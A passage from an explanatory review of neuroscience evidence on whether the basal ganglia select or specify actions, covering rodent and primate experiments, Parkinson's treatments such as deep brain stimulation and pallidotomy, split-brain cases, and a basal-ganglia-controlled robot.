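Li and Jin's "triple control" model resolves the contradiction by splitting the indirect pathway into two groups of cells. One suppresses the competing actions, and the other suppresses the chosen action. The first group normally dominates because it inhibits the second, through connections that weaken with heavy use.

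In the model, destroying the whole indirect pathway makes choices worse because it removes the useful suppression of competing actions. Exciting the whole pathway also makes choices worse, because it weakens the connections between the groups and so frees the cells that oppose the chosen action from inhibition. Briefly silencing the pathway frees those cells too, but they fire too weakly to do much harm, and choices improve. Accuracy therefore follows an inverted U and is highest when activity in the indirect pathway is moderate.

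The model also predicted that the effect of a light pulse to the indirect pathway would depend on how active the circuit already was. Li and Jin tested this by stimulating each pathway either 1 or 7 seconds into the wait while recording from the output cells. Only the indirect pathway's effect changed between the two times. This is encouraging, but the editors of *eLife*, which published the work, noted that direct evidence for a second indirect pathway is still lacking.

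The opposite results could also come from differences between the two interventions, even if the pathway doesn't contain two opposed groups. The mice resumed the task two weeks after the first dose of toxin, which gave their brains time to adapt. The toxin also probably affected more of the striatum than the silencing did, because the researchers made cells vulnerable to the toxin at four sites on each side of the brain but injected the gene for silencing at only one.

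### A contest in the superior colliculus

The competition between actions may happen outside the basal ganglia, even if the basal ganglia can change a choice. Lee and Sabatini, in *Striatal indirect pathway mediates exploration via collicular competition*, trained thirsty mice to lick a left spout after one tone and a right spout after another. Just after the tone for left, they excited indirect-pathway cells in part of the right striatum for a tenth of a second. Correct choices dropped by 82 percentage points, and most of the errors were licks to the right.

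Lee and Sabatini tested whether the light only blocked the leftward lick, leaving the mice to do the next best thing. They stopped rewarding the right spout until the mice no longer licked it. After the tone for right, these mice mostly did nothing, but exciting the indirect pathway in the left striatum at that moment made them lick to the left. With no rightward lick to block, the stimulation must have triggered an action. It triggered only an action that was still rewarded, since stimulating the right striatum no longer produced licks to the right spout.

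Recordings from the superior colliculus suggested how this happens. Each half of the colliculus promotes licking towards the opposite side. Exciting the indirect pathway on the right lowered activity in the right half and raised it in the left. When Lee and Sabatini silenced the right half directly, the left half also became more active, and the mice made the same mistakes. The halves therefore seem to inhibit each other, like feeding and drinking in the toy circuit, and the basal ganglia seem to favour one half by suppressing the other. A direct connection from the output cells to the opposite half may contribute too.

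This evidence suggests that the basal ganglia strongly influence which action is selected, but that at least part of the competition is distributed selection in the midbrain. Redgrave and colleagues had expected distributed selection in many places, so the result doesn't refute them. But it makes "selector" a less natural name for the basal ganglia, since they would have the same effect on behaviour if they strongly biased a competition that took place elsewhere.

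To choose well, an animal must also avoid acting too soon. Bruno Cruz, Joseph Paton and colleagues trained mice to judge whether the gap between two tones was short or long, and to hold still until the second tone. Paton described the method in an account from their institute (Hollender, 2022) as a way to study "resisting and succumbing to temptation". The direct and indirect pathways were active together during movement, but had opposing effects while the mice waited. In the dorsolateral striatum, a region closely tied to movement, indirect-pathway cells on each side suppressed tempting actions towards the opposite side. Direct-pathway cells there did little to promote such actions, but those in the dorsomedial striatum, nearer the middle of the brain, did promote them. Promotion and suppression therefore came partly from different striatal regions, so the circuit is more complicated than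 a single switch with "go" and "stop" inputs.

The circuit's influence on choice also varies from moment to moment. Bolkan, Stone and colleagues (2021) found in *Opponent Control of Behavior by Dorsomedial Striatal Pathways Depends on Task Demands* that the two dorsomedial pathways had strong and opposite effects only when a task was mentally demanding. Even within one task, silencing a pathway affected choices much more when mice seemed to be weighing evidence than when they seemed to be repeating earlier choices. An experiment may therefore find no effect on choice because the animal was in a state in which other circuits controlled its choices.

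### Two reaches twenty degrees apart

Nearly all these experiments compared very different actions, such as going left and going right. Park, Polidoro and colleagues argue in *Conjoint specification of action by neocortex and striatum* (2025) that such comparisons can't distinguish selection from specification. A cell that helps choose between left and right will fire differently for the two, and so will a cell that sets the direction of movement.

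Their alternative is to compare actions that are nearly the same. Suppose that each cell in a specifying circuit fires most for one direction, and less as the movement departs from it:

rate = baseline + gain × cos(movement direction − preferred direction)

If the preferred directions are spread evenly and the cells are otherwise alike, the correlation between the population's activity during two movements is the cosine of the angle between the movements. The correlation is −1 for opposite movements and 0.94 for movements 20 degrees apart, so the patterns for the 20-degree pair are almost identical. A selecting circuit with a separate group of cells for each action should produce clearly different patterns in both cases.

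Park and colleagues had mice reach for and pull a robotic joystick that appeared in either of two places, 20 degrees apart, with either light or heavy resistance. They recorded 933 striatal cells and 732 cells in the primary motor cortex of five mice, many of them at the same time. Striatal activity followed almost the same course for both positions. It was statistically indistinguishable from the activity of a simulated specifying circuit and far outside the range of a simulated selecting circuit.

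Selection theory could still hold in a coarser form, in which the striatum chooses "reach and pull" and the motor cortex fills in the angle and force. Bogacz and Gurney's suggestion that one channel might cover many similar movements fits this version. Park and colleagues tested it too. If the striatum sent only the coarse command, its activity should reveal less about the angle and force than activity in the motor cortex does. But a classifier could identify the joystick's position and resistance about equally well from equal numbers of cells in either region, and reconstructions of the hand's path were also about equally good. Classification and reconstruction were both worse from a premotor region whose input to the striatum the mice needed to start reaching reliably, so this information isn't equally available throughout the motor system.

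Park and colleagues conclude that the cortex and striatum specify movements jointly. A successful classifier can't rule out that information in the striatum is merely a copy of what the cortex sends it. To address this, they simulated two connected populations and checked which arrangements reproduced their data. In the best match, both populations contributed to the movement. This evidence is useful but indirect, because it depends on how realistic the simulated connections are.

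A more basic difficulty is that the mice never had to choose between two joysticks. One appeared at a time, and its position and resistance stayed the same for a block of trials. The mice had to adjust their reach to the joystick's position, but no second reach competed for the same limb. This is hardly a selection problem in the sense Redgrave and colleagues use. The experiment is good evidence that the striatum helps specify a reach, but it reveals little about what the striatum does when two actions compete.

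Janelia, the institute where most of the team works, went further in its announcement (2025) and said that the striatum isn't involved in selection as previously thought. It also described behaviour as the product of "many partial agents working together". The phrase is figurative, since nothing in the recordings suggests that the striatum or the cortex has a goal of its own.

In a similar comparison, Rodrigues-Vaz, Athalye and colleagues (2025) imaged striatal cells while mice pushed or pulled on a joystick that couldn't move. They concluded, in *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions*, that groups of these cells specify and control such fine actions. Although a push and a pull on a fixed joystick look almost the same, the forces are in opposite directions and presumably need opposing muscles. By Park and colleagues' reasoning, a difference in striatal activity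 between pushes and pulls would therefore fit either view.

### Output cells that fire more during movement

In many tasks, more output cells increase their firing than decrease it. This is a problem for the disinhibition account, because if movement begins when output cells pause, most of them should either pause or keep firing as before.

Falasconi, Kanodia and Arber (2025), in *Dynamic basal ganglia output signals license and suppress forelimb movements*, recorded 646 output cells in 17 mice that reached through a slit for a food pellet. The researchers divided the task into nine short stages, from starting the reach to handling the food. Of the cells, 72% fired less than usual in at least one stage, 88% fired more than usual in at least one, and most did both. One cell might pause during the reach and fire faster as the paw came back, while a neighbour did the opposite.

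The pattern followed individual movements. If a mouse reached twice in quick succession, the pauses and increases for reaching occurred twice. If a reach took longer, the pauses that accompanied it lasted longer. If the mouse turned back before it got to the pellet, some of the pauses that normally accompanied pulling back didn't occur. Falasconi and colleagues manipulated output cells while recording from the brainstem cells that those output cells contact, and concluded that pauses release movements and increases suppress them.

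These findings are close to what Redgrave and colleagues' theory predicts if the competing actions are as small as "extend the arm" and "pull it back". The output cells would release one movement while holding back the next. At that scale, selection and specification start to merge, because choosing a sequence of small enough movements sets the shape of the larger movement they form.

The results in *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time* are much harder to fit into the theory, because they are the reverse of what disinhibition predicts. When mice reached for drops of water, total activity among the output cells rose. Exciting the cells made the paw move faster without changing the success rate, and even a 12.5-millisecond burst sped up the paw and bent its path. Silencing the cells for four seconds made reaching rare and slow, and a 12.5-millisecond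 pause cut short a reach that was under way. These effects also contradict Falasconi and colleagues' conclusion that increased firing suppresses movement.

These results also bear on whether incompatible actions occur together when the output cells fall silent. The researchers didn't report this. When they used a drug to reduce the cells' activity more mildly over a wider area, the mice still got the water as often as before, but with slower, shorter movements and more attempts. The mice seemed to choose the right action but specify its movements poorly. The evidence is limited, because the task offered one spout and one useful action. Strong silencing may also release opposing muscles at the same time, so that the arm stalls. Measuring those muscles' activity would help to test this.

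The researchers suggest that output activity might stabilize a motor command that other signals build up, so that the command decays when the output pauses. They call this account speculative. They also couldn't rule out that the output cells inhibit inhibitory cells further downstream, in which case more output would release some targets.

The subthalamic nucleus also seems to do more than hold movements back. In *Beyond the Brake*, Yoshida, Krauzlis and Hikosaka (2025) recorded from 187 of its cells in two monkeys. The monkeys accepted rewarding objects by looking at them and rejected the others by looking away or not looking at all. About 89% of the cells belonged to groups that responded more strongly to rewarding objects, and the researchers interpret this activity as helping to start the accepted action. When these cells responded later, the eyes tended to move later too, although the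 relationship was weak.

This is a problem for any theory in which the subthalamic nucleus is only a brake. It is less so for the GPR model, where subthalamic activity reflects the combined salience of all actions. A rewarding object should increase that total, so cells that supply the shared excitation would also fire more for good objects than for bad ones. The nucleus also excites the external globus pallidus, which inhibits the output cells, so it could partly help to release an action. Yoshida and colleagues recorded the cells without stimulating them, so their data can't show which of these effects mattered for the monkeys' choices.

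### A few thousand switches

The anatomy is also puzzling, because the striatum's signal converges on far fewer output cells and then has to spread out again. Humphries worked out the second step from maps of the mouse brain. For each cell in the mouse's substantia nigra pars reticulata, there are somewhere between 13 and 154 cells in the areas it contacts.

If each output cell could only be on or off, the roughly 12,000 cells in the mouse's main output nucleus could carry at most about 12,000 bits at a time. That is very little for shaping a reach from moment to moment, but plenty for specifying an action, since seven bits are enough to pick one out of a hundred. So the bottleneck is mainly an argument against a simple on/off code, and it counts against selection only if the basal ganglia must also control the details of the movement.

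Humphries's own proposal is that output cells act as "dynamic weights". Each cell contacts many targets, some strongly and some weakly, and this fixed pattern of strengths is what mathematicians call a basis function. The cell's firing rate determines how much its pattern counts. If the list **a** holds the firing rates and the table **D** holds the connection strengths, the inhibition **f** that reaches the targets is

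**Da** = **f**

It helps if firing rates can rise as well as fall, as a small example shows. Suppose cell A inhibits three targets with strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0, and cell B inhibits them with strengths of 0, 0.5 and 1. (Humphries writes inhibition as negative, but I use positive numbers for simplicity.) At rest, both cells fire 30 times a second, and each target receives 30 units of inhibition. If A drops to 10 while B stays at 30, the targets receive 10, 20 and 30. The first target is now much freer to act, but the second has been partly released as a side effect. If B rises to 50 at the same time, the targets receive 10, 30 and 50, so the second target is back at its resting level and the third is more firmly suppressed.

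Humphries applied this idea to eye movements. If the superior colliculus were a 20 by 20 grid of possible gaze targets, controlling each target separately would take 400 output cells. If each cell instead covered a whole row or column, 40 would be enough. Pausing one row cell and one column cell could then move gaze to the point where that row and column cross. A competing target in the same column would also lose some of its inhibition, so the cell covering its row would have to fire faster to keep it suppressed. In this scheme, increases in firing help the circuit pick one target.

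The proposal is compatible with both selection and specification. The same equation applies whether a patch of activity in the colliculus determines where the eyes go or its size determines how fast they move. On this view, the output cells send control signals whose effect depends on the area that receives them, and they do not encode actions or speeds. That would explain why different laboratories have linked the same cells to such different things as the timing of a lick, the length of a lever press and the position of the head. One testable prediction is that an output cell should fire in nearly the same way each time an animal repeats an action exactly, but Humphries knew of no good measurements of this.

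### Which region commits first

A central selector should show the choice before the cortex does, but in recordings from monkeys the choice mostly appears in the cortex first. *Should I stay or should I go?* describes an experiment in which two cues indicated two possible reaches, and a later cue showed which was correct. Before the later cue, the dorsal premotor cortex, an area that helps prepare movements, represented both reaches at once. Afterward, activity for the correct reach grew and activity for the other faded. *Cortico-basal ganglia networks subserving goal-directed behavior mediated by conditional visuo-goal association* reports that signals for the chosen action appeared in the globus pallidus 30 milliseconds later than in the cortex.

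David Thura and Paul Cisek made the strongest case of this kind in a 2017 paper, *The Basal Ganglia Do Not Select Reach Targets but Control the Urgency of Commitment*. Their monkeys watched tokens jump one by one from a central circle to one of two others, and had to guess which would end up with more. They could answer at any time. Because the evidence changed with every jump, the researchers could tell when a monkey stopped weighing the options and committed to one. Activity in the premotor and motor cortex followed the evidence. Cells in the globus pallidus didn't distinguish between the targets until the cortex had settled on one. Before that, their activity changed with the growing urgency to decide.

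In this account, the basal ganglia influence when an animal decides and how much evidence it waits for, while the cortex determines which option it chooses. The account also fits the basal ganglia's effects on vigour, since an animal in a hurry both decides and moves faster.

The result is hard to reconcile with theories in which the basal ganglia compare the evidence for each reach. It is weaker evidence about competition between feeding and escape, which may not share a map in the cortex. The GPR model also predicts early cortical activity, since the cortex supplies many of the saliences. The timing of commitment is a sharper test, and in Thura and Cisek's task the cortex committed to a reach before basal ganglia output distinguished the options.

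Larger surveys make the choice even harder to locate. The International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that run the same experiment, published *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* in 2025. Researchers recorded more than 620,000 cells in 279 brain areas while mice turned a small wheel left or right to move a pattern on a screen. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere. Finding such activity in the basal ganglia, as Li and Jin did, is therefore only weak evidence that they make the choice.

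Ethan Richman and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the imagined case of an animal that must feed or drink. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (2023), they gave hungry and thirsty mice a free choice between food and water at equal distances. The mice took one several times in a row, then switched to the other at an unpredictable moment. Activity across many brain regions reflected a lasting goal and predicted what a mouse would take next.

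The researchers modelled this with a single state that drifts at random over a landscape with a valley for each need. The state stays in one valley for a while, which gives persistence, and occasionally moves into the other. Eating and drinking change the shape of the landscape. The model works without a central selector, but it doesn't describe the wiring that would create the valleys, and a signal found in many places may still have started in one of them.

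### What would separate the theories

Stimulation experiments have established that the basal ganglia can change which action a mouse performs, but not that they normally do so, because the light makes thousands of cells fire together in a pattern that may never occur naturally. Humphries notes that experiments on output fibres to the thalamus have this weakness. Exciting all the fibres stops licking, which would happen whether the cells are switches or dynamic weights. Exciting small groups of fibres separately would be more informative, since his theory predicts that each group would produce a different state in the cortex.

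The tasks are another limitation. Delevich and colleagues observe that much of the evidence on choice comes from tasks with two options and constrained movement. With only two options, suppressing one is almost the same as selecting the other. The advantages of a central selector are also supposed to appear when many systems compete, and few compete in an animal whose head is fixed in front of two spouts.

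Results also depend on the recording method. Park and colleagues argue that calcium imaging, which measures a slow glow in active cells, can miss fine differences that electrodes detect. Methods that average over a whole nucleus could also miss a small group of cells that pause while a larger group is active.

A better test would present two similar targets at the same time, so that the options compete but differ in detail. Researchers would record from the output nuclei, the colliculus and the cortex together, and disturb a few output cells either before or after the animal commits to a target. If early disturbance switched the target and left the reach normal, that would be strong evidence for selection. If the animal still reached for the original target, only more slowly or along a bent path, specification would be the better description. None of the experiments described here combined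 all these features.

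## Damage, disease and drugs: what happens when selection fails

Damage to a central selector should disturb many unrelated behaviours at once, because they all depend on it. If its output nuclei fall silent, they should release actions that lost the competition, and if they become overactive, they should block every action. If selection is distributed instead, losing one region should affect only the choices made there.

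### Stuck open and stuck shut

Redgrave and colleagues found support for the central selector in older animal experiments. In some, researchers silenced rats' output cells by injecting the substantia nigra with muscimol, a drug that imitates GABA. In others, they blocked GABA's effect in the superior colliculus. Both methods removed the inhibition that normally restrains the colliculus. The rats turned towards anything that touched their whiskers and bit it if they could. They also kept reacting to repeated touches, which normal rats learn to ignore. Monkeys given similar injections made compulsive eye movements.

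The rats could still coordinate their heads and mouths well enough to find and bite a moving object, so that coordination must come from outside the basal ganglia. This supports the view that the basal ganglia select actions rather than specify their details, at least for biting. But an object at the whiskers strongly triggers one action, so these experiments show a failure to suppress an action and provide little evidence about how the brain chooses between two. Touching both sides of the face at once would test that better. The rat might try to turn both ways, or the two halves of the colliculus might inhibit each other so that it turns only one way.

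When disinhibition fails everywhere, animals barely move and respond only to especially strong stimuli. Smaller disturbances have narrower effects. The striatum contains a rough map of the body, and inactivating one part of it impairs tasks that use the matching body part. Rats that have lost their cortex still eat, groom, mate and defend themselves in a basic way, but damage to the relevant parts of the basal ganglia seriously disrupts these behaviours, even though brainstem circuits organize them. This is good evidence that many systems depend on the basal ganglia, although a general loss of vigour could also explain the disruption.

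Changes in dopamine also have broad effects. Moderate increases tend to make animals switch between behaviours more readily, and moderate decreases tend to make them switch less. Amphetamine, which boosts dopamine transmission, makes striatal cells respond more strongly to their inputs, which may make it easier for competing actions to interrupt the current one.

The simplified formula for the GPR model shows how one general change could cause either kind of failure. With saliences of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, it released only the first action. If losing dopamine raises the constant from 0.05 to 0.15, the first output rises from 0 to 0.1 and no action goes ahead, unless a strong stimulus raises the first salience to 1.0 and returns its output to zero. If excess dopamine instead lowers the constant to −0.25, the first two outputs are both zero and both actions go ahead together.

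Redgrave and colleagues suggested that several human disorders might be failures of action selection. On their account, the selector fails to release actions in Parkinson's disease, to suppress them in Huntington's disease and Tourette's syndrome, and to end them in obsessive-compulsive disorder. The idea is attractive, but almost any symptom could count as a failure of selection, so testing it requires more specific predictions.

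### Parkinson's disease and the drugs that treat it

In Parkinson's disease, the cells that supply the striatum with dopamine gradually die. Patients move slowly and stiffly, and many have a tremor. They also have trouble switching from one action to another, as the selector theory predicts. But they are slow even when there is only one thing to do, and slow throughout a movement as well as at its start. Action specification explains this slowness at least as well as action selection does.

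*Clinical severity in Parkinson's disease is determined by decline in cortical compensation* describes a task in which the number of permitted responses varied from trial to trial. Patients were slower and less accurate than healthy people and missed more trials. Those who did worse tended to have more severe slowness in daily life. The paper links the severity of the disease to a decline in the cortex's ability to compensate. In any lesion study, symptoms reflect both the damage and the brain's compensation for it, so a mild deficit doesn't prove that the damaged part did little.

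The main drug for Parkinson's disease is levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. It can cause dyskinesia, involuntary movements that typically appear when dopamine levels peak. In *Striatal lateral inhibition regulates action selection in a mouse model*, Twedell, Bair-Marshall and colleagues (2024) investigated whether weak inhibition between striatal cells contributes to dyskinesia. They destroyed the dopamine supply on one side of the brain in mice, then gave some of the mice levodopa every day. In slices of healthy brain, the strongest of these inhibitory connections ran from D2 cells to D1 cells. The connections weakened after dopamine loss and recovered with long-term levodopa. A drug that imitates dopamine at D2 receptors weakened them again.

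Twedell and colleagues then gave D2 cells in living mice an artificial receptor. A second drug, infused into the striatum, acted on this receptor to reduce the release of GABA there without changing how readily the cells fired. The researchers used a dose of levodopa low enough to improve movement without causing dyskinesia. When they weakened the local inhibition, the same dose caused dyskinesia. Mice without the receptor had no dyskinesia, and neither did mice that received the second drug without levodopa.

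Inhibition within the striatum therefore seems to protect against unwanted movements when dopamine is high. This may partly answer Humphries and Gurney's question about what the striatum's internal wiring is for. The researchers interpret dyskinesia as a failure of action selection, but they measured involuntary movements in mice that had nothing to choose between. The drug may also have reduced inhibition of striatal cells other than D1 cells.

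### Hasty choices under stimulation

When drugs no longer work well enough, surgeons can implant electrodes that deliver more than a hundred electrical pulses a second, a treatment called deep brain stimulation. In Parkinson's disease the usual target is the subthalamic nucleus, and stimulating it has effects similar to those of a lesion there. If this nucleus supplies the shared excitation that delays action when several options are strong, stimulation should make patients hasty in exactly those situations.

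In *Hold your horses*, Frank, Samanta and colleagues (2007) asked patients and healthy older people to choose between symbols that had earned rewards with different probabilities. A choice between 80% and 30% is easy, while one between 80% and 70% involves more conflict. According to the review *Effects of deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, healthy older people, patients without electrodes and patients with their stimulators off all slowed down for the difficult pairs. With stimulation on, patients answered the difficult pairs faster than the easy ones, particularly when both symbols were good. Dopamine medication didn't cause this haste but, unlike stimulation, it made patients worse at learning from bad outcomes.

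Patients may have sped up, rather than merely stopped slowing down, because two strong options can trigger a response sooner than one. Suppose that, without the brake, a good option has a 50% chance of triggering a response within a second and a poor option has a 10% chance. If options act independently, a good and a poor option together produce a response within a second 55% of the time, and two good options do so 75% of the time.

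Later results are mixed. *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Scherrer, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reviewed four studies of choices under high conflict, with a total of 65 patients. Two found that stimulation made patients more impulsive and two did not. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Induces Impulsive Responses* (London, Pourfar and Mogilner, 2019) tested eight patients with a listening task. Their accuracy was consistent with a lowered decision threshold only on left-sided trials.

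*Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* (Herz, Frank and colleagues, 2024) finds more consistent support in the timing of errors. A missing brake should increase fast errors in particular. In the Simon task, people respond with one hand to a cue that may appear on the side of the other hand. Two of three studies found that stimulation increased errors only among the fastest responses to conflicting cues, and the third found a similar trend. But when patients had to cancel a response already under way, stimulation improved performance in some studies, worsened it in others and had no overall effect in the rest.

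One reason for the disagreement may be that switching off a stimulator brings back tremor, slowness and discomfort. In one study, stimulating a part of the thalamus that surgeons target for tremor improved stopping just as much, so patients may have done better simply because they felt and moved better.

Short bursts of stimulation largely avoid this problem, because researchers can compare trials within one session. Herz and colleagues describe an experiment in which patients judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. Patients normally gathered more evidence when the motion was hard to judge. Stimulation abolished this extra caution only when it came 400 to 500 milliseconds after the dots appeared. In a second experiment, bursts around the time the dots appeared affected how long patients took to decide, and bursts several hundred milliseconds later affected how fast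 the patients moved. The two effects were uncorrelated, so the nucleus seems to influence deciding and moving separately.

The same haste appears outside Parkinson's disease. *Decisional impulsivity and the associative-limbic subthalamic nucleus in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Voon, Droux and colleagues, 2016) found that stimulation also led patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder to decide on less evidence. The effect also depends on the frequency of stimulation. In a double-blind experiment with 17 Parkinson's patients, *20 Hz beta stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus improves response inhibition* (Kricheldorff, Sauer and Witt, 2025) found that a much lower frequency helped patients hold back responses.

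Another complication is that a lesion or an electrode aimed at one nucleus may also affect fibres that serve others. *Hyperdirect projections from the supplementary motor area mediate subthalamic stimulation effects* reports that, during stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, 19 patients responded faster and made more responses that they should have withheld. These changes were related to how far the stimulated region overlapped with fibres connecting the nucleus to a cortical area that helps to start movements.

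There is good evidence that the subthalamic nucleus can delay a choice when caution is useful, but weaker evidence that it determines which option wins. *Subthalamic stimulation causally modulates human voluntary decision-making to stay or go* reports that patients who were free to act or do nothing chose to act more often under stimulation, but a lower threshold for acting would have the same effect. Thura and Cisek's theory that the basal ganglia control urgency also fits these results.

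Hasty choices are also different from the compulsive gambling, shopping or eating that some Parkinson's patients develop. Scherrer and colleagues combined 12 studies covering 582 patients and found that 28% had such disorders before surgery and 6% afterwards. The rate probably fell because surgery lets patients take less dopamine medication. Herz and colleagues argue that the medication makes people more sensitive to possible gains and less sensitive to downsides, while stimulation shortens deliberation. A person can therefore decide too quickly without becoming more attracted to risk.

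### Surgery that should make things worse

The effects of pallidotomy are the hardest evidence for the selector theory to explain. In this older operation, surgeons destroy part of the internal globus pallidus, one of the two main output nuclei of the basal ganglia and especially important for limb movements in primates. If inhibition from this nucleus holds back unwanted actions, destroying part of it should release them.

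Instead, the operation often reduces them. *Surgical Treatment of Dyskinesia in Parkinson's Disease* describes 14 patients with severe levodopa-induced dyskinesia who had a lesion made on one side of the brain. Six months later, dyskinesia on the opposite side of the body had fallen by 92%. Other symptoms improve as well. In a randomized trial cited by *An update on advanced therapies for Parkinson's disease*, after six months, patients who had the operation on one side scored 32% better on a standard scale of movement symptoms than patients on medication alone.

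Magnusson and Leventhal (2021), in *Revisiting the "Paradox of Stereotaxic Surgery"*, describe how widely the problem extends. Pallidotomy relieves both too little movement and too much, including the involuntary postures of dystonia. Patients who were slow before the operation tend to speed up, but those who moved at a normal speed slow down. Lesions or inactivation also slow previously healthy subjects. Yet lesions of the subthalamic nucleus, which should reduce activity in the output nuclei, can make healthy subjects fling their limbs involuntarily, as the standard account predicts.

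Many actions also survive. *Motor sequences and the basal ganglia* (2010) describes two monkeys that made sequences of four reaches, some well practised and some random. When researchers inactivated the part of the internal globus pallidus that controls movement, the reaches became slower and less accurate. The impairment was almost the same for both kinds of sequence, which suggests a problem with performing reaches rather than choosing their order. *A neurocomputational view of the effects of Parkinson's disease on speech production* reports that speech, one of the most complex motor skills, also remains largely intact in many patients after pallidotomy on both sides of the brain.

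### What defenders of the selector can reply

One reply is that losing part of the brain differs from receiving a faulty signal from it. Drivers may manage better at a junction whose traffic lights are dead than at one whose lights turn green at random. Similarly, destroying a diseased output nucleus might help because it stops a disruptive signal from reaching healthy areas. *Basal ganglia contributions to motor control* (2010) points out that studies of disease often confuse these two effects, since a patient's symptoms combine the lost function of the basal ganglia with disturbances in the areas they influence. However, if patients choose well after the signal has gone, the rest of the brain must be able to make many choices without it.

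Williams (2023), in *Basal ganglia functional connectivity network analysis does not support the 'noisy signal' hypothesis*, tested whether the basal ganglia transmit noise in untreated Parkinson's disease, using recordings from seven patients who moved a joystick. If they do, variability in their activity should be related to variability in the muscles. Williams found such a relationship only when patients had taken their medication. Without medication, activity was more variable, but the basal ganglia seemed functionally disconnected from the cortex. The result counts against a simple version of the noise explanation, though some comparisons used only two patients.

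Magnusson and Leventhal propose a more radical change to the theory. They suggest that the basal ganglia mainly adjust the timing of activity in loops between the thalamus and cortex, and that these loops generate the movement. In singing zebra finches, a spike from the birds' equivalent of the pallidum silences its target cell in the thalamus for only about 5 milliseconds, which shifts the timing of the target's spikes without lowering its average firing rate. If Magnusson and Leventhal are right, stopping a badly timed signal could relieve several kinds of symptom.

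Defenders can also argue that practised choices no longer need the selector. In *Pallidal Deep Brain Stimulation Enhances Habitual Behavior*, Maith, Apenburg and Hamker (2025) simulated basal ganglia that learn quickly from rewards and gradually train a direct connection from cortex to thalamus. They compared the model with data from dystonia patients who learned which of two options earned rewards before the two were switched. Patients chose the unrewarded option more often with pallidal stimulation on. Simulated stimulation had a similar effect because it weakened the influence of the basal ganglia and gave the trained direct connection more control. The researchers who ran the patient study had interpreted the same choices as exploration, and the data fit either interpretation.

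In *Dissociating the contributions of sensorimotor striatum*, rats learned one sequence of movements both as an automatic routine and with a cue for each step. Lesions of the striatum slowed the movements in both conditions, but disrupted their order only in the automatic one. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if shortcuts explain why actions survive surgery, because practised behaviour should then survive damage better than unfamiliar behaviour. The results may differ from those of the monkey experiment because the damage was different. The rats lost their striatum but kept their output nuclei, which could go on sending abnormal signals, whereas the researchers silenced part of the monkeys' output directly.

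The simplest reply, and perhaps the best, is that the operation removes much less than the whole selector. Surgeons usually destroy part of one output nucleus, often on one side, and leave the substantia nigra in place. The operation's effects also reveal more about limb movements than about competition between eating, drinking and fleeing, for which Redgrave and colleagues thought a central selector most useful. This reply protects the theory but leaves its main claim largely untested in people.

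These results also suggest that a central selector makes a brain more vulnerable to some faults than to others. A fault in dopamine signalling or in one small nucleus can disturb walking, speaking and deciding at once, but losing part of the selector's output often does less harm than leaving a diseased circuit intact.

### Two hands at odds

Damage elsewhere can divide control so that it looks much more like a conflict between two agents. The corpus callosum is a band of fibres that connects the left and right halves of the cortex. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. In 1945 the psychiatrist Andrew Akelaitis described patients whose hands worked against each other after this operation. In later cases, one hand buttoned a shirt while the other undid it, or one put down an object the other had just picked up. The left hand is usually the one that interferes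 with what the patient says they want to do.

Each half of the brain mainly controls the opposite hand and has its own basal ganglia. The corpus callosum carries some fibres from the cortex to the striatum on the other side, so cutting it removes one route by which the two sets of basal ganglia could share information. Each set might still make a clean choice for the hand it controls. But when one hand does up a button and the other undoes it, their actions conflict even though they use different muscles. Something must therefore coordinate the choices made for each hand.

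The connection between the brain's hemispheres can cause interference between the hands as well as prevent it. Elizabeth Franz and colleagues reported in 1996 that people with a severed corpus callosum could draw a different shape with each hand at the same time without the distortions that healthy people show. The timing of their hands remained linked, so some coordination must use other routes.

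Some of the actions look purposeful, but they don't show that each half of the brain has become a subagent with its own plan. A hand that undoes buttons may only be responding to the buttons in front of it. The evidence would be stronger if the hand changed its method when blocked or anticipated the other hand's next move.

The damage is also rarely confined to the connection. Many cases follow strokes that extend into the nearby frontal lobe, and frontal damage alone can make a hand grasp things against its owner's wishes. Surgical patients have usually had severe epilepsy for years. After surgery, conflict between the hands often fades within weeks, although the cut fibres don't grow back. Patients can watch what the other hand is doing, and the two halves of the brain still communicate through deeper connections.

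## Robots and simulated agents with different selectors

Lesions and drugs rarely change only the selector. But in a robot or simulated agent, a researcher can replace the selector, keep the body, behaviours and task the same, and rerun the trial.

Such experiments can make two comparisons that are easy to confuse. One compares a single learner that handles every need with a group of modules that each handle one need. The other compares central selection with distributed selection, and it only makes sense when there are several modules to choose between. If an agent does better with modules than without, that is a reason to have modules, but it is not evidence that a central selector should choose between them.

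### A basal ganglia model on wheels

*A robot model of the basal ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2006) used the GPR model, with its loop through the thalamus and cortex, to control a small robot. The robot was a wheeled cylinder 6 centimetres across, with a gripper arm and infrared sensors with a range of about 2.5 centimetres. The task imitated what hungry rats do in an unfamiliar box, where they keep to the walls at first and later carry food to a corner. Small cylinders served as food, and lamps marked two corners as nests.

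Five behaviours competed for the motors: looking for a cylinder, picking one up, looking for a wall, following a wall, and putting a cylinder down. The salience of each was a weighted sum of what the robot sensed and two simulated drives, "hunger" and "fear". Three of the behaviours could also raise their own salience at a critical stage with what the researchers called a busy signal. Two of the formulas were

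search = −0.12·cylinder − 0.12·gripper − 0.06·fear + 0.45·hunger

follow wall = 0.12·wall + 0.14·gripper + 0.21·fear + 0.25·busy + 0.25

where the sensed terms are +1 if the thing is present and −1 if it is absent. Fear starts at 1 and fades. Hunger starts at 0.2 and grows until the robot drops a cylinder in a nest.

At first, a robot beside a wall with an empty gripper has a salience of 0.44 for following the wall and 0.27 for searching. If the busy signal is ignored, searching has the higher salience after about 30 seconds. In the trial the paper describes most fully, the robot didn't leave the wall until 52 seconds, when searching led by about 0.52 to 0.39. Persistence from the thalamic loop probably caused much of this delay.

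The researchers called a selection clean if the model released one behaviour almost completely and the others hardly at all. In five trials of five minutes each, selection was clean on 84.4% of time steps. On 9.7% the model released a behaviour only partially, and on 5.9% it released nothing, mostly when both drives were low. It never fully released two behaviours at once. On 10.1% of steps the current behaviour kept control even though a rival had higher salience.

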